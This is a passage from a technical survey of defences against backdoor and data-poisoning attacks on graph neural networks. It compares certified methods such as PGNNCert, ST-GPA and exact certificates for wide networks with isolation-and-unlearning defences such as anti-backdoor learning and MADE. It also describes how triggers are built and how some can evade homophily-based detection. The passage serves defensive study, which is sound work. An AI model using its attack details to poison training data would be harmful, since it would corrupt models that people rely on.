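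PGNNCert assumes that the attacker changes edges, nodes and features but not labels. Its certificate therefore does not cover the standard backdoor, even when only one graph is poisoned. It can apply to a clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker puts the trigger only in graphs that already have the target label.

Even then, the budget is small because it covers all changes across the training set. PGNNCert uses 60 models for graph classification by default, so it can certify at most 30 changes. An attacker who adds one edge to each of 49 graphs exceeds that limit. On Twitter, the 13-node trigger changes about 38 edges per graph, or nearly 1,900 across 49 graphs.

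#### Results on clean data

With a GCN as the base classifier and no attack, PGNNCert is at most five percentage points less accurate than a single network on the four node-classification datasets. The loss can be larger in graph classification. On AIDS, accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.88 with division by edge and to 0.96 with division by node, and on MUTAG it falls from 0.71 to 0.64 with either.

The paper compares certified accuracy with that of bagging on two sets of protein structures.

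| Dataset | Changed edges | Bagging | PGNNCert, by edge | PGNNCert, by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 0 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PROTEINS | 5 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| PROTEINS | 10 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| DD | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| DD | 5 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| DD | 10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The training set is half of the PROTEINS graphs and contains roughly 40,000 edges, so a budget of ten edges is about one edge in 4,000. At that budget, every certified accuracy in the table is below one half, which is worse than a classifier that always returns the more common of the two labels.

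The comparison also depends on the attack. Bagging has to allow for five changed edges being in five different graphs. Its certificate then covers any change to those graphs, including a large trigger and a new label, while PGNNCert's covers only the five edges. Against a backdoor, bagging therefore gives a stronger guarantee for the predictions it does certify.

#### New nodes as triggers

PGNNCert is better suited to node-classification triggers made of new nodes. When dividing by node, it can certify predictions against up to 25 new nodes with its default of 50 models, enough for three-node triggers in eight places. This holds only if the new nodes have no training labels and the nodes they attach to keep theirs.

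In the transductive setting, a trigger attached to the test node counts toward the same budget, so the certificate covers the training data and the test input together. In tests with new nodes that had five edges each, division by node gave higher certified accuracy than all the randomized defences in the comparison, while division by edge did worse than one of them.

In node classification, the bound for altered features holds only for altered nodes that are neither labelled training nodes nor the node being classified. The proof in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, like AGNNCert's, relies on the fact that a node without edges cannot affect other nodes. But every subgraph contains every node and its features, so if the attacker rewrites the features of a labelled training node, all the models train on the new features. If the attacker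 rewrites those of the test node, all the votes may change.

#### Combining both kinds of split

A defender could also train model $i$ on its own group of training graphs, each reduced to its subgraph $i$, and have it label subgraph $i$ of the test graph. Each altered training graph could then change at most one vote, even if the attacker also relabelled it, and so could each altered subgraph of the test graph. The number of changed votes is therefore at most the number of altered training graphs plus the number of altered test subgraphs, which gives a joint certificate.

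If graphs are divided by node, the standard attack on Twitter could change up to $49 + 6 = 55$ votes, so the defender would need at least 110 models. A test graph with 63 nodes would then have less than one node per subgraph. This combination could be practical only with fewer poisoned graphs or much larger test graphs, and none of the work discussed here tests it.

### Why splitting fails on one sparse graph

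In their 2026 paper, Gosch and colleagues apply partition aggregation to transductive node classification. They split the labels, the edges or both among the models, and assume that the attacker cannot change the node features. The features determine where everything goes. If $X_v$ stands for the features of node $v$, its label goes to the part given by $h(X_v)$, and an edge between $u$ and $v$ goes to the part given by

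$$h(X_u \,\|\, X_v) + h(X_v \,\|\, X_u),$$

where $\|$ joins two strings, and adding both orders gives the same result whichever node comes first. A relabelled node stays in its part, so each wrong label changes at most one vote, as does each added or deleted edge. The proof does not require the training items to be independent of each other, which nodes in a graph are not. It only requires that an attacker who changes one item cannot move the others.

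The certificate is easy to prove, but the models are inaccurate because each trains on few labels. Cora-ML, a citation network, has 2,810 nodes in seven classes, and 843 of them have training labels. When these labels are split among 80 models, each model gets about ten, and the vote is right only about 40% of the time, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on all the labels. With 100 models, the vote's accuracy falls to just over 20%.

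Splitting the edges also leaves each model with little data. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so with 50 models, each gets about 160 edges among 2,810 nodes, and most nodes have no neighbours. With more than about 30 models, the vote is less accurate than a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that labels each node from its own features and ignores the edges. Image datasets are much larger, so even with 1,000 models, each CIFAR-10 model has 50 labelled images.

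### ST-GPA: filling in the missing labels and edges

Gosch and colleagues propose Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation (ST-GPA), which fills in missing labels and edges separately within each part of the data, so a poisoned item still affects only one model.

For labels, each part first spreads its few known labels along the edges:

$$Q^{(i+1)} = \alpha \tilde{A}\, Q^{(i)} + (1-\alpha)\,Y.$$

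The matrix $Q$ holds a score for each node and class, $Y$ holds the known labels, and $\tilde{A}$ records the edges, scaled by the nodes' degrees. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a node's scores depend mostly on its neighbours. Once the scores converge, the defender gives pseudo-labels to the 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class. The defender then trains a GNN on the true and pseudo-labels, adds that GNN's 50 most confident predictions for each class as further labels, and trains the final model.

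On Cora-ML, each of these steps can add up to 350 pseudo-labels to about ten true ones. Spreading the labels first works best, because a GNN trained on only ten labels produces poor pseudo-labels. Ten pseudo-labels per class are too few, and with 600 or more, too many are wrong. A poisoned label may well corrupt hundreds of pseudo-labels in its part, but this doesn't weaken the certificate, which already counts that model's vote as lost.

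To add edges, the defender trains a GNN on each sparse part and connects the pairs of nodes that the GNN most confidently places in the same class. The defender then trains a second GNN on the enlarged graph. There can be up to 20 times as many new edges as edges in the original graph. With 800 models on Cora-ML, each part has about ten original edges and may receive up to 160,000 new ones.

#### What the certificates reach

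When there is no attack, these steps raise accuracy to around 80% if the defender splits labels, 76% if the defender splits edges and 67% if the defender splits both. Results are similar for three types of GNN.

The number of models limits how many changes a certificate can cover. With 80 models, the label certificate can cover at most 40 wrong labels, or 4.7% of the training labels on Cora-ML. With 800 models, the edge certificate can cover at most 400 changed edges, about 5% of all edges. A prediction reaches either limit only if the models vote unanimously.

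Gosch and colleagues present most certified accuracies as curves but give exact figures for one comparison, which uses a two-class version of Cora-ML. The other method in the comparison applies to very wide networks and comes from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024).

| Wrong training labels | ST-GPA | Exact certificate for wide networks |
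|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 68.7% ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2% ± 1.4 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

The exact method can handle only about 20 to 40 labels in total, so 5% means one or two wrong labels and 10% means two to four. Having so few labels to split puts ST-GPA at a disadvantage. Its result at 5% also varies too much to show which method is better.

It's not clear how much a real attack could reduce accuracy. When Gosch and colleagues added edges to the graph that were chosen to mislead a single GCN, the vote among 800 models lost almost no accuracy. But that attack was not designed to defeat a vote, and they describe designing one for that purpose as an open problem.

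#### Cost and type of graph

Training one model for the label certificate on Cora-ML takes 6.4 seconds on an older graphics card, so 80 models take less than nine minutes. The label certificate also works on a citation network with 169,343 nodes. The edge certificate does not scale as well, because finding and training on so many artificial edges is slow and uses a lot of memory on large or dense graphs.

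ST-GPA also assumes that connected nodes tend to belong to the same class. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, a similar citation network, the share is 81%. A fraud network in which fake accounts connect mainly to genuine ones would not meet this assumption.

### The model that ignores edges

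An MLP gives the same prediction no matter how many edges an attacker changes, so its certified accuracy against such attacks equals its ordinary accuracy. Gosch and colleagues therefore consider a certificate against changed edges useless if its certified accuracy is lower than an MLP's accuracy, and they argue that PGNNCert's certificates fail this test.

To check, they ran PGNNCert's code on its original data splits, using division by node. They used 60 models because the code ran out of memory with more. PGNNCert's certified accuracy was below the MLP's on every dataset, while ST-GPA's was above the MLP's for small enough budgets. The table compares published accuracies without an attack. The MLP and GCN figures are from Gosch and colleagues, and PGNNCert's are from its own paper.

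| Dataset | MLP | One GCN | PGNNCert, by edge | PGNNCert, by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 68% | 68% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 67% | 67% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 83% | 85% |

On Cora-ML and CiteSeer, PGNNCert is less accurate than the MLP even before an attack. The gap grows with the attack budget, and PGNNCert's certified accuracy for 25 changes on Cora-ML is 58.8%. On CiteSeer, the MLP is also more accurate than an ordinary GCN, so the edges there may not be very useful.

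The published figures for PubMed do not fit the criticism, because PGNNCert's accuracy there is at least ten points higher than the MLP's, which should keep it ahead for small budgets. The two papers use different networks and prepare the data differently, which may explain the discrepancy. The PGNNCert paper compares the method with randomized defences but not with an MLP.

A stricter version of the same test would compare ST-GPA with a model that starts with no true edges and adds artificial ones by the same procedure. That model would be as immune to changed edges as an MLP. It might also be nearly as accurate as ST-GPA, because when each part has ten true edges and thousands of artificial ones, most of what the model learns must come from the features and labels. The comparison with a plain MLP can't show how much the true edges contribute.

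Against backdoors, ignoring edges stops only triggers made entirely of edges. An attacker could still use altered features as the trigger and relabel the training nodes. Ignoring edges also doesn't help on Twitter, where each node's only feature is its number of edges. Without that feature, a network could use only the number of nodes in the graph.

### Which backdoors ST-GPA covers

The combined certificate for labels and edges covers backdoors that relabel some training nodes and add or delete edges among existing nodes. It is a joint certificate because changed edges around the test node count towards the same budget. ST-GPA does not cover triggers that add nodes or alter features, because every model trains on all the nodes and their features.

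The combined certificate is very weak on small datasets. Labels and edges are so scarce that the defender can use only about ten models, which limits the certificate to five changes. Gosch and colleagues report hardly any usable certified accuracy against even one wrong label or changed edge, although filling in the missing data raises ordinary accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points.

PubMed is larger and can support 200 models, each with about 30 labels and 220 true edges. The certificate can then cover at most 100 changes. If each poisoned node requires two changes, a wrong label and one trigger edge, the certificate can cover at most 50 poisoned nodes, or 0.8% of the training labels. Covering all 50 would leave no changes for the trigger at the test node.

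The certificate for labels alone may be more useful against backdoors, although Gosch and colleagues do not discuss this use. Suppose an attacker adds triggers of any kind to the graph and relabels some of the nodes that carry them. If the certificate covers the number of wrong labels, the prediction for a triggered test node is the same as it would be if the triggers stayed in the graph but every label were correct. A network trained that way is unlikely to learn to associate the trigger with the target label, because all the training nodes that carry the trigger would be correctly labelled.

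RAB, by contrast, covers the trigger patterns but not the wrong labels. Neither RAB nor a label certificate protects against a trigger that would mislead a cleanly trained network, and a label certificate also doesn't protect against clean-label backdoors. On Cora-ML, a 5% poisoning rate means 42 wrong labels, just above the limit of 40 for a vote among 80 models.

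## Exact certificates for very wide networks

Certificates based on splitting the training data treat each model as a black box, so they assume that one poisoned item can change its vote. A defender who knows how the model learns can calculate how far poisoned data could move its prediction. This is usually too hard for neural networks, but it is possible for very wide ones because their training has a simple mathematical description.

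Gosch and colleagues used this description in a 2024 paper to certify predictions against altered node features, and Sabanayagam and colleagues later used it to certify them against wrong labels. The label certificate is exact, meaning that it fails only when some attack within the budget changes the prediction. The feature certificate is not exact, so a prediction it fails to certify may still be safe.

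### What the attacker may change

The feature certificate is for node classification. The attacker may change the features of certain suspect nodes, each by at most $\delta$ in a chosen norm, but not the edges or labels. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, for example, every feature of a suspect node can change by up to $\delta$. In the backdoor setting, the attacker may also change the test node's features by up to $\delta$, so the result is a joint certificate.

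The defender has to know which nodes are suspect. When Gosch and colleagues report a result for 10% of the nodes, they assume the defender has verified the other 90%. Unlike a certificate based on splitting, theirs does not cover an attacker who can pick any 10%. A defender who can't verify any nodes has to treat them all as suspect, which makes the bounds very pessimistic if the attacker controls only a few.

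### Training as a convex problem

When a network takes a training step on node $j$, its output for node $i$ changes too. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly the two are linked:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\left\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_i,\ \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_j \right\rangle\right].$$

Here $f_\theta(G)_i$ is the network's output for node $i$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how this output responds to each weight. The kernel is large when the same changes to the weights move both outputs in the same direction. It is averaged over the random initial weights. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training, so the defender can compute it from the graph and the architecture alone.

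Suppose there are two classes, written as $y_i = \pm 1$, and the network trains with the soft-margin loss, which penalises outputs that are wrong or not clearly right. An infinitely wide network then makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that compares a test node $t$ with the $m$ labelled nodes:

$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}.$$

The sign of $p_t$ is the predicted class. Training only has to find the weights $\alpha_i$, by solving

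$$\min_{0 \le \alpha_i \le C}\ \left(\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} (\alpha_i y_i)\,Q_{ij}\,(\alpha_j y_j)\ -\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\right),$$

where $C$ caps the weight of any one labelled node. This problem is convex, so it has no local minima in which training could get stuck, and every solution gives the same predictions.

### The worst attack as a mixed-integer programme

The defender now has two nested problems. The attacker chooses features that push $p_t$ towards the other class, and for each choice, training finds new weights. Gosch and colleagues turn the two into a single problem that standard software can solve.

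1. Replace training with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. If $\widetilde{Q}$ is the kernel after the attack, every labelled node $i$ must satisfy
$$y_i\sum_{j=1}^{m} \widetilde{Q}_{ij}\,(\alpha_j y_j) = 1 + u_i - v_i, \qquad u_i\alpha_i = 0, \qquad v_i(C-\alpha_i) = 0,$$
with $u_i, v_i \ge 0$. Because training is convex, these conditions hold for its solutions and for nothing else.
2. Turn the products that must equal zero into switches. The condition $u_i\alpha_i = 0$ means that at least one of the two values is zero, and a variable that is either 0 or 1 can choose which. The condition on $v_i$ works the same way.
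3. Bound the kernel. The features $X$ affect it only through the dot products in $XX^T$. With the $\ell_2$ norm, the dot product of two suspect nodes can change by at most $\delta\|x_i\|_2 + \delta\|x_j\|_2 + \delta^2$. Carrying such limits through the kernel's formula gives a lower bound $Q^L_{ij}$ and an upper bound $Q^U_{ij}$ for each entry.
4. Replace each remaining product $\alpha_j\widetilde{Q}_{ij}$ with a new variable $Z_{ij}$ that lies between $\alpha_j Q^L_{ij}$ and $\alpha_j Q^U_{ij}$.

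The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, in which all equations and inequalities are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. If the clean prediction is positive, the solver minimises $p_t$. The prediction is certified if this minimum is above zero.

The method loses exactness in its last step, which lets every kernel entry take its own worst value, even though a single change to the features might not produce all of these values at once. Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with an attack that optimises the features through the whole training process. The certificates nearly matched the attack's results for small $\delta$, but there was a gap for larger $\delta$.

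The programme has $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables, of which $2m$ are switches. With 20 labelled nodes, that is 541 variables, including 40 switches. With the 843 labelled nodes in the ST-GPA experiments on Cora-ML, it would have more than 700,000 variables, including 1,686 switches, for each class and each test node.

### Graphs help against small changes to features

Gosch and colleagues tested two-class versions of Cora-ML and of WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, with 20 labelled nodes in each. They also used the full seven-class Cora-ML and random graphs of 200 nodes, 80 of them labelled. The architectures included GCN and GIN, as well as three other types of GNN:

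- SGC, a GCN without the nonlinear step between layers.
- APPNP, which makes a prediction from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges.
- GraphSAGE, which gives a node's own vector and those of its neighbours separate weights.

The paper plots certified accuracy as curves, and its clearest results are comparisons with an MLP, which ignores the edges.

| Suspect nodes | Dataset | Certified accuracy of the GNNs |
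|---|---|---|
| All labelled nodes | Cora-ML and WikiCS, two classes | Above the MLP's for every GNN |
| 10% of labelled nodes | Cora-ML and WikiCS, two classes | Above the MLP's for every GNN |
| 10% of unlabelled nodes | Cora-ML, two classes | Above the MLP's for nearly every GNN if $\delta \le 0.1$ |
| 2% of unlabelled nodes | WikiCS, two classes | Above the MLP's only for small enough $\delta$ |
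| 5% of unlabelled nodes | Cora-ML, seven classes | Above the MLP's only for SGC |
| 10% of unlabelled nodes, and the test node | Cora-ML, two classes | Above the MLP's for most GNNs |

The rows for unlabelled nodes are a hard test for the GNNs, because an MLP never trains on those nodes, while a GNN is exposed to them through the edges. Even so, the GNN often has the higher certified accuracy. The last row is the backdoor setting.

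On the random graphs, adding edges raised a GCN's certified accuracy when $\delta$ was small and lowered it when $\delta$ was large. This is plausibly because averaging over more neighbours dilutes a small change, while a large change reaches more nodes.

SGC did especially well, but this may be partly because the kernel bounds are tighter for it. GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracies. Gosch and colleagues say that both add up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. This describes GIN better than GraphSAGE, since their version of GraphSAGE averages the neighbours' vectors before adding the node's own.

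### One wrong label is often enough

The problem is easier when the attacker changes only labels, because the kernel does not depend on them and stays fixed. The unknown products now involve a label that is either $+1$ or $-1$, and linear constraints can represent such products exactly. The certificate of Sabanayagam and colleagues is therefore exact, but it needs $3m$ switches instead of $2m$.

They applied it to Citeseer, a citation network with six classes, using 20 labelled nodes per class. The table shows certified accuracy when one, two or three of the 120 labels are wrong.

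| Network | No wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| SGC | 65.3% | 35.3% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| GCN with skip connections (Skip-PC) | 66.7% | 20.3% | 0.7% | 0% |

Because this certificate is exact, the fall from 66.0% to 10.7% means that for most nodes the GCN classifies correctly, an attacker could change the prediction by altering a single training label. With a black-box certificate, the same fall might only mean that the proof is weak.

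However, the best label to alter may differ from node to node, and an attacker can poison the training set only once. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also compute a collective certificate, which finds the one set of wrong labels that changes the most predictions. The next table shows the share of 50 test predictions that this attack leaves unchanged on the two-class version of Cora-ML, which has 20 training labels. This share includes predictions that were already wrong before the attack.

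| Wrong labels | GCN | SGC | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 45.2% | 37.6% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

With four wrong labels, no individual prediction is certified, but the collective certificate guarantees that any single attack leaves 43.6% of the GCN's predictions unchanged. It doesn't identify which ones, so it is useful for judging a model but not for trusting a particular prediction.

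The figures barely change between four and five wrong labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on several datasets but did not identify the cause. Four wrong labels may be enough to push nearly every node into one class. The surviving predictions would then be those already in that class, and a fifth wrong label would change little.

More edges and a higher share of edges within classes improved robustness to small numbers of wrong labels. SGC ranked above GCN on average on every dataset. Extra layers usually reduced robustness. No architecture was the most robust on all datasets. For one wrong label on the two-class Cora-ML, APPNP had the highest certified accuracy at 79.1%, compared with 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for an MLP.

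#### The cost of an exact answer

Certifying one prediction on a two-class dataset takes seconds to minutes, while a collective certificate takes 4.2 hours on average and up to three days. The exact certificate was too slow to compute on the full Cora-ML, so Sabanayagam and colleagues used a relaxed version that treats each class separately. On Citeseer, the relaxed version gave almost the same results as the exact one. On Cora-ML, it took about 20 minutes per node, so certifying all roughly 2,700 unlabelled nodes one after another would take more than five weeks.

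The feature certificate has similar limits. Certifying one prediction on the full Cora-ML graph took between one minute and ten hours, and Gosch and colleagues tested 100 nodes.

### Fewer parts and stronger votes

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch et al., 2026) reduces the computation required and combines the resulting certificate with partition aggregation. According to the paper, the earlier label certificate is practical only up to a few hundred training points. Under certain conditions, the new version gives an exact answer in polynomial time.

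This could happen when $C$ is very small, because all the weights $\alpha_i$ then reach their cap whatever the labels are, and $p_t$ becomes a plain sum over the labelled nodes. The attacker's best choice is to change the labels that contribute most to the winning class, and the defender can find them by sorting.

To certify a vote, Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate $\rho_i^c$, the smallest number of wrong labels that would make model $i$ vote for class $c$. The defender then looks for the smallest total number of wrong labels that would overturn the result. Suppose five models choose between two classes, and all vote for the correct one. The attacker has to change three votes. The usual certificate assumes that one wrong label is enough to change each vote, so it covers two wrong labels. If every model can withstand three wrong labels in its own part of the data, changing each vote takes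 four, and the certificate covers 11.

On CIFAR-10, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more wrong labels, at the median, than 1,000 models under the usual assumption. The defender therefore doesn't have to split the data so finely, which would help with graphs that have few labels. On Cora-ML, ten models would have about 84 labels each, compared with about ten each when ST-GPA uses 80 models.

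But the gain depends on how many wrong labels each model can withstand. On Citeseer, one wrong label among 120 is enough to change most of a GCN's correct predictions, and the usual certificate already assumes that models are about this fragile. If models trained on parts of Cora-ML are as fragile, calculating $\rho_i^c$ would add little.

### From infinite width to real networks

Both graph papers obtained all their results from SVMs, without training a network of finite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has $h$ units, the output differs from the SVM's by at most an amount of order

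$$\frac{\ln h}{\sqrt{h}},$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as $h$ grows. This shrinks slowly. Reducing it to a tenth of its value at $h = 64$ takes a layer of about 40,000 units.

The constants in the bound are also unknown, so nobody can check whether a particular network is wide enough for its certificate to hold. The equivalence requires the soft-margin loss and a linear last layer, so it does not directly cover networks trained with a different loss. For most networks in use, these results therefore suggest which architectures are robust but do not guarantee that individual predictions are.

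A defender who needs a guarantee can use the SVM itself as the classifier. The certificate then holds with certainty, without any assumption about width. The graph must still have few enough labels for the solver to finish.

### Subgraph triggers

The backdoor certificate covers only triggers made of small changes to node features. It does not cover the standard attack, which changes edges and labels, or triggers made of new nodes. The kernel shows why edges are harder. For an SGC with one hidden layer, it is

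$$Q = 2\,S^2\,XX^T\,(S^T)^2,$$

where $S$ records the edges, usually scaled by the nodes' degrees. If only the features change, $S$ is constant and the bounds on $XX^T$ carry straight through. An added edge changes $S$, which appears four times in the product, and can therefore alter the kernel for many pairs of nodes at once. Gosch and colleagues leave certificates for such changes as an open problem.

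If the attacker also relabels the nodes that carry a subgraph trigger, the label certificate can still help, in the same way as ST-GPA's. On Citeseer, however, only 10.7% of nodes have both a correct GCN prediction and such a certificate, even when the attacker can relabel just one node.

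## Isolating and unlearning poisoned training graphs

On the Twitter graphs, neither random subsampling nor splitting the training data comes close to providing a usable certificate against the standard attack. A defence that preserves accuracy and stops known attacks may therefore be more useful than a certified one, even though it could fail against a new attack.

Isolation and unlearning defences try to pick out the poisoned samples during training, then train the network to stop linking them with the target label. They produce one network instead of a vote among hundreds, and they assume no limit on the size of the trigger. But nearly all the results below are for attacks that don't take the defence into account.

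### Anti-backdoor learning

The approach comes from image classification. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which is high when the network gives a sample's label a low probability. Under every attack, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. A trigger always comes with the same label, so it is easier to learn than the differences between real classes.

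Low loss alone is still a poor guide, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and many clean ones eventually reach a low one. The first stage of the defence therefore widens the gap. If $\ell$ is the loss on one sample and $D'$ the poisoned training set, the defender spends the first 20 epochs minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D'}\left[\operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(f(x),y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

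While a sample's loss is above the threshold $\gamma$, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss. Once the loss drops below $\gamma$, the sign flips and training raises it. Clean samples stay near the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to fall below it because they are so easy to learn. Li and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the sample's label, and then isolate the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.

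When the trigger was a simple grid pattern, using the threshold increased the proportion of poisoned images among the isolated CIFAR-10 images from 26% to 100%.

In the second stage, the defender minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{rest}}}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{sus}}}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right],$$

where $D_{\text{sus}}$ holds the isolated suspects and $D_{\text{rest}}$ everything else. The minus sign turns gradient descent into gradient ascent for the suspects, so training makes their current label, usually the target label, less likely. In the experiments, 60 epochs of ordinary training on all the data came between the two stages to restore clean accuracy, and unlearning took up the last 20 epochs.

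Isolating 1% of the images leaves about 90% of the poisoned ones in the training data. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Unlearning the same images reduced it to 3%. The trigger is linked to a single label, so unlearning that link on a few images largely removes it for the rest.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%. Clean accuracy after training on poisoned data was 85%, compared with 84% without the defence. An undefended network trained on clean data reached 89%, although Li and colleagues describe the defended result as nearly the same as training on clean data. When nothing was poisoned, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points on three image datasets. Isolation adds less than 10% to the training time on CIFAR-10.

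### Isolating in several rounds

A single round of isolation can miss poisoned samples whose loss stays high and wrongly select clean samples from classes that are easier to learn. In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023) use the loss only as a starting point and then examine the network's internal values.

1. Take the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as the poisoned set $P$ and the 20% with the highest loss as the clean set.
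2. For each channel, which is one output of one layer, compute
$$d = \max_{x \in P} f(x) - (\mu + 3\sigma),$$
where $f(x)$ is the channel's value for sample $x$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over the clean set. The channels with the largest $d$ probably respond to the trigger.
3. Add up each sample's values in these channels, and split all the samples into two clusters by the total.
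4. Add the samples in the cleaner cluster to the clean set and return to step 2, for up to eight rounds.

The larger clean set gives a better estimate of what is normal for each channel, which improves the choice of channels in later rounds. In a test with the grid trigger, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time after one round of isolation and 0.5% after two. With a pattern blended into the whole image, the rate fell from 98.7% to 50.5% and then to 0.7% in the third round.

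At a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the isolation step of anti-backdoor learning found 90.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly isolated 1.1% of the clean ones. Progressive isolation found 99.95% and wrongly isolated 0.06%. Progressive isolation also tolerates a poor starting set, because a few clean samples in $P$ hardly affect a maximum. It found more than 99% of the poisoned images even when 80% of the starting set was clean.

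Chen and colleagues also limit the unlearning by raising the loss on an isolated sample only while the network still predicts that sample's label, since going further damages the network's other predictions. After training on poisoned data, their method averaged 94.5% clean accuracy over nine attacks, compared with 89.4% for anti-backdoor learning. All these results are for images.

### Low loss on graphs

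In *MADE*, Lin, Li and Wang (2024) tested how well isolation by loss works on graphs. They used the AIDS dataset of molecules and three protein datasets. PROTEINS and PROTEINS_full are labelled by whether each protein is an enzyme, and ENZYMES covers six kinds of enzyme. They poisoned 10% of the training graphs with Xi and colleagues' attack, which fits the trigger to each graph, and isolated the same number of graphs. If they had chosen those graphs at random, about 10% of them would have been poisoned.

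| Dataset | Isolated graphs that are poisoned, anti-backdoor learning | Isolated graphs that are poisoned, MADE |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 34% | 82% |
| PROTEINS | 90% | 94% |
| PROTEINS_full | 10% | 92% |
| ENZYMES | 93% | 94% |

Isolation by loss is unreliable on graphs. It does no better than chance on PROTEINS_full, and two-thirds of the graphs it isolates on AIDS are clean, but it works almost as well as MADE on the other two datasets.

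Lin and colleagues explain the failures by showing that networks learn poisoned and clean graphs at similar speeds. But they show this on the PROTEINS dataset, where poisoned graphs can be picked out by their loss nine times out of ten, so their explanation is incomplete.

The success of isolation by loss may depend partly on when the loss is measured. *LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in node classification the loss on poisoned nodes does fall early, but the fall then spreads to nearby clean nodes. Its defence therefore isolates nodes at the epochs when the losses on poisoned and clean nodes differ most. Nobody has shown whether better timing would make isolation by loss work on AIDS or PROTEINS_full.

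Unlearning is also harder on graphs. On PROTEINS, unlearning whole graphs until the trigger had no influence reduced accuracy by over 15%. Graph datasets are small, with 2,000 graphs in AIDS and 600 in ENZYMES compared with 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, so each mistake matters more. Lin and colleagues point out that the trigger takes up only a small part of a poisoned graph, and the rest contains structure that the network could learn from.

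### Isolation by homophily

MADE, short for Mask Graph Defense, relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. A graph's homophily score is the average cosine similarity between the features of linked nodes,

$$\operatorname{homo}(G) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \operatorname{sim}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $x_i$ holds the features of node $i$. Xi and colleagues' triggers lower this score. On AIDS, the average is 0.98 for clean graphs and 0.85 for poisoned ones, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.06. The gaps on the other three datasets are between 0.09 and 0.18.

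MADE flags a graph if its score is more than one standard deviation from the average of the whole training set. If 10% of the AIDS graphs are poisoned, the average is about 0.967 and the standard deviation about 0.047, which puts the lower cut-off at 0.92. This is three standard deviations of the clean scores below the clean average, so the rule should flag very few clean graphs. But if nothing is poisoned, the cut-off rises to 0.96, and the rule would flag roughly one clean graph in six, assuming the scores are close to normally distributed.

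When the rule flags too few graphs, MADE fills the suspect set with those that have the lowest loss after a short period of ordinary training. It omits anti-backdoor learning's sign function, which Lin and colleagues say can prevent graph networks from converging. The graphs with the highest loss form the clean set. On the AIDS dataset, the loss adds little to homophily. With 10% of the graphs isolated, homophily alone is right 81% of the time, the loss alone 38%, and the two together 82%.

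The score works less well when features carry little information. On the Twitter graphs, where degree is the only feature, every graph would score 1 with or without a trigger, because the cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1. The defender would have to encode the degrees differently. An attacker can also avoid inserting a subgraph of unusual nodes. *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning* proposes triggers that change existing edges instead, and one version uses cosine similarity to choose the edges.

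### Fifty poisoned graphs among 1,000

The table covers a case where 50 of 1,000 training graphs are poisoned, the 5% rate of the standard attack. It uses the isolation rates that Lin and colleagues measured on the AIDS dataset with 10% of the graphs poisoned. Applying those rates here assumes that the results depend only on the ratio of isolated to poisoned graphs. Lin and colleagues seem to have swapped the headings for precision and recall, since some values are impossibly high under the printed headings, and the table corrects for this.

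| Graphs isolated | Method | Poisoned, isolated | Poisoned, missed | Clean, wrongly isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | loss | 9 | 41 | 16 |
| 25 | homophily and loss | 23 | 27 | 2 |
| 50 | loss | 19 | 31 | 31 |
| 50 | homophily and loss | 41 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | loss | 38 | 12 | 62 |
| 100 | homophily and loss | 48 | 2 | 52 |
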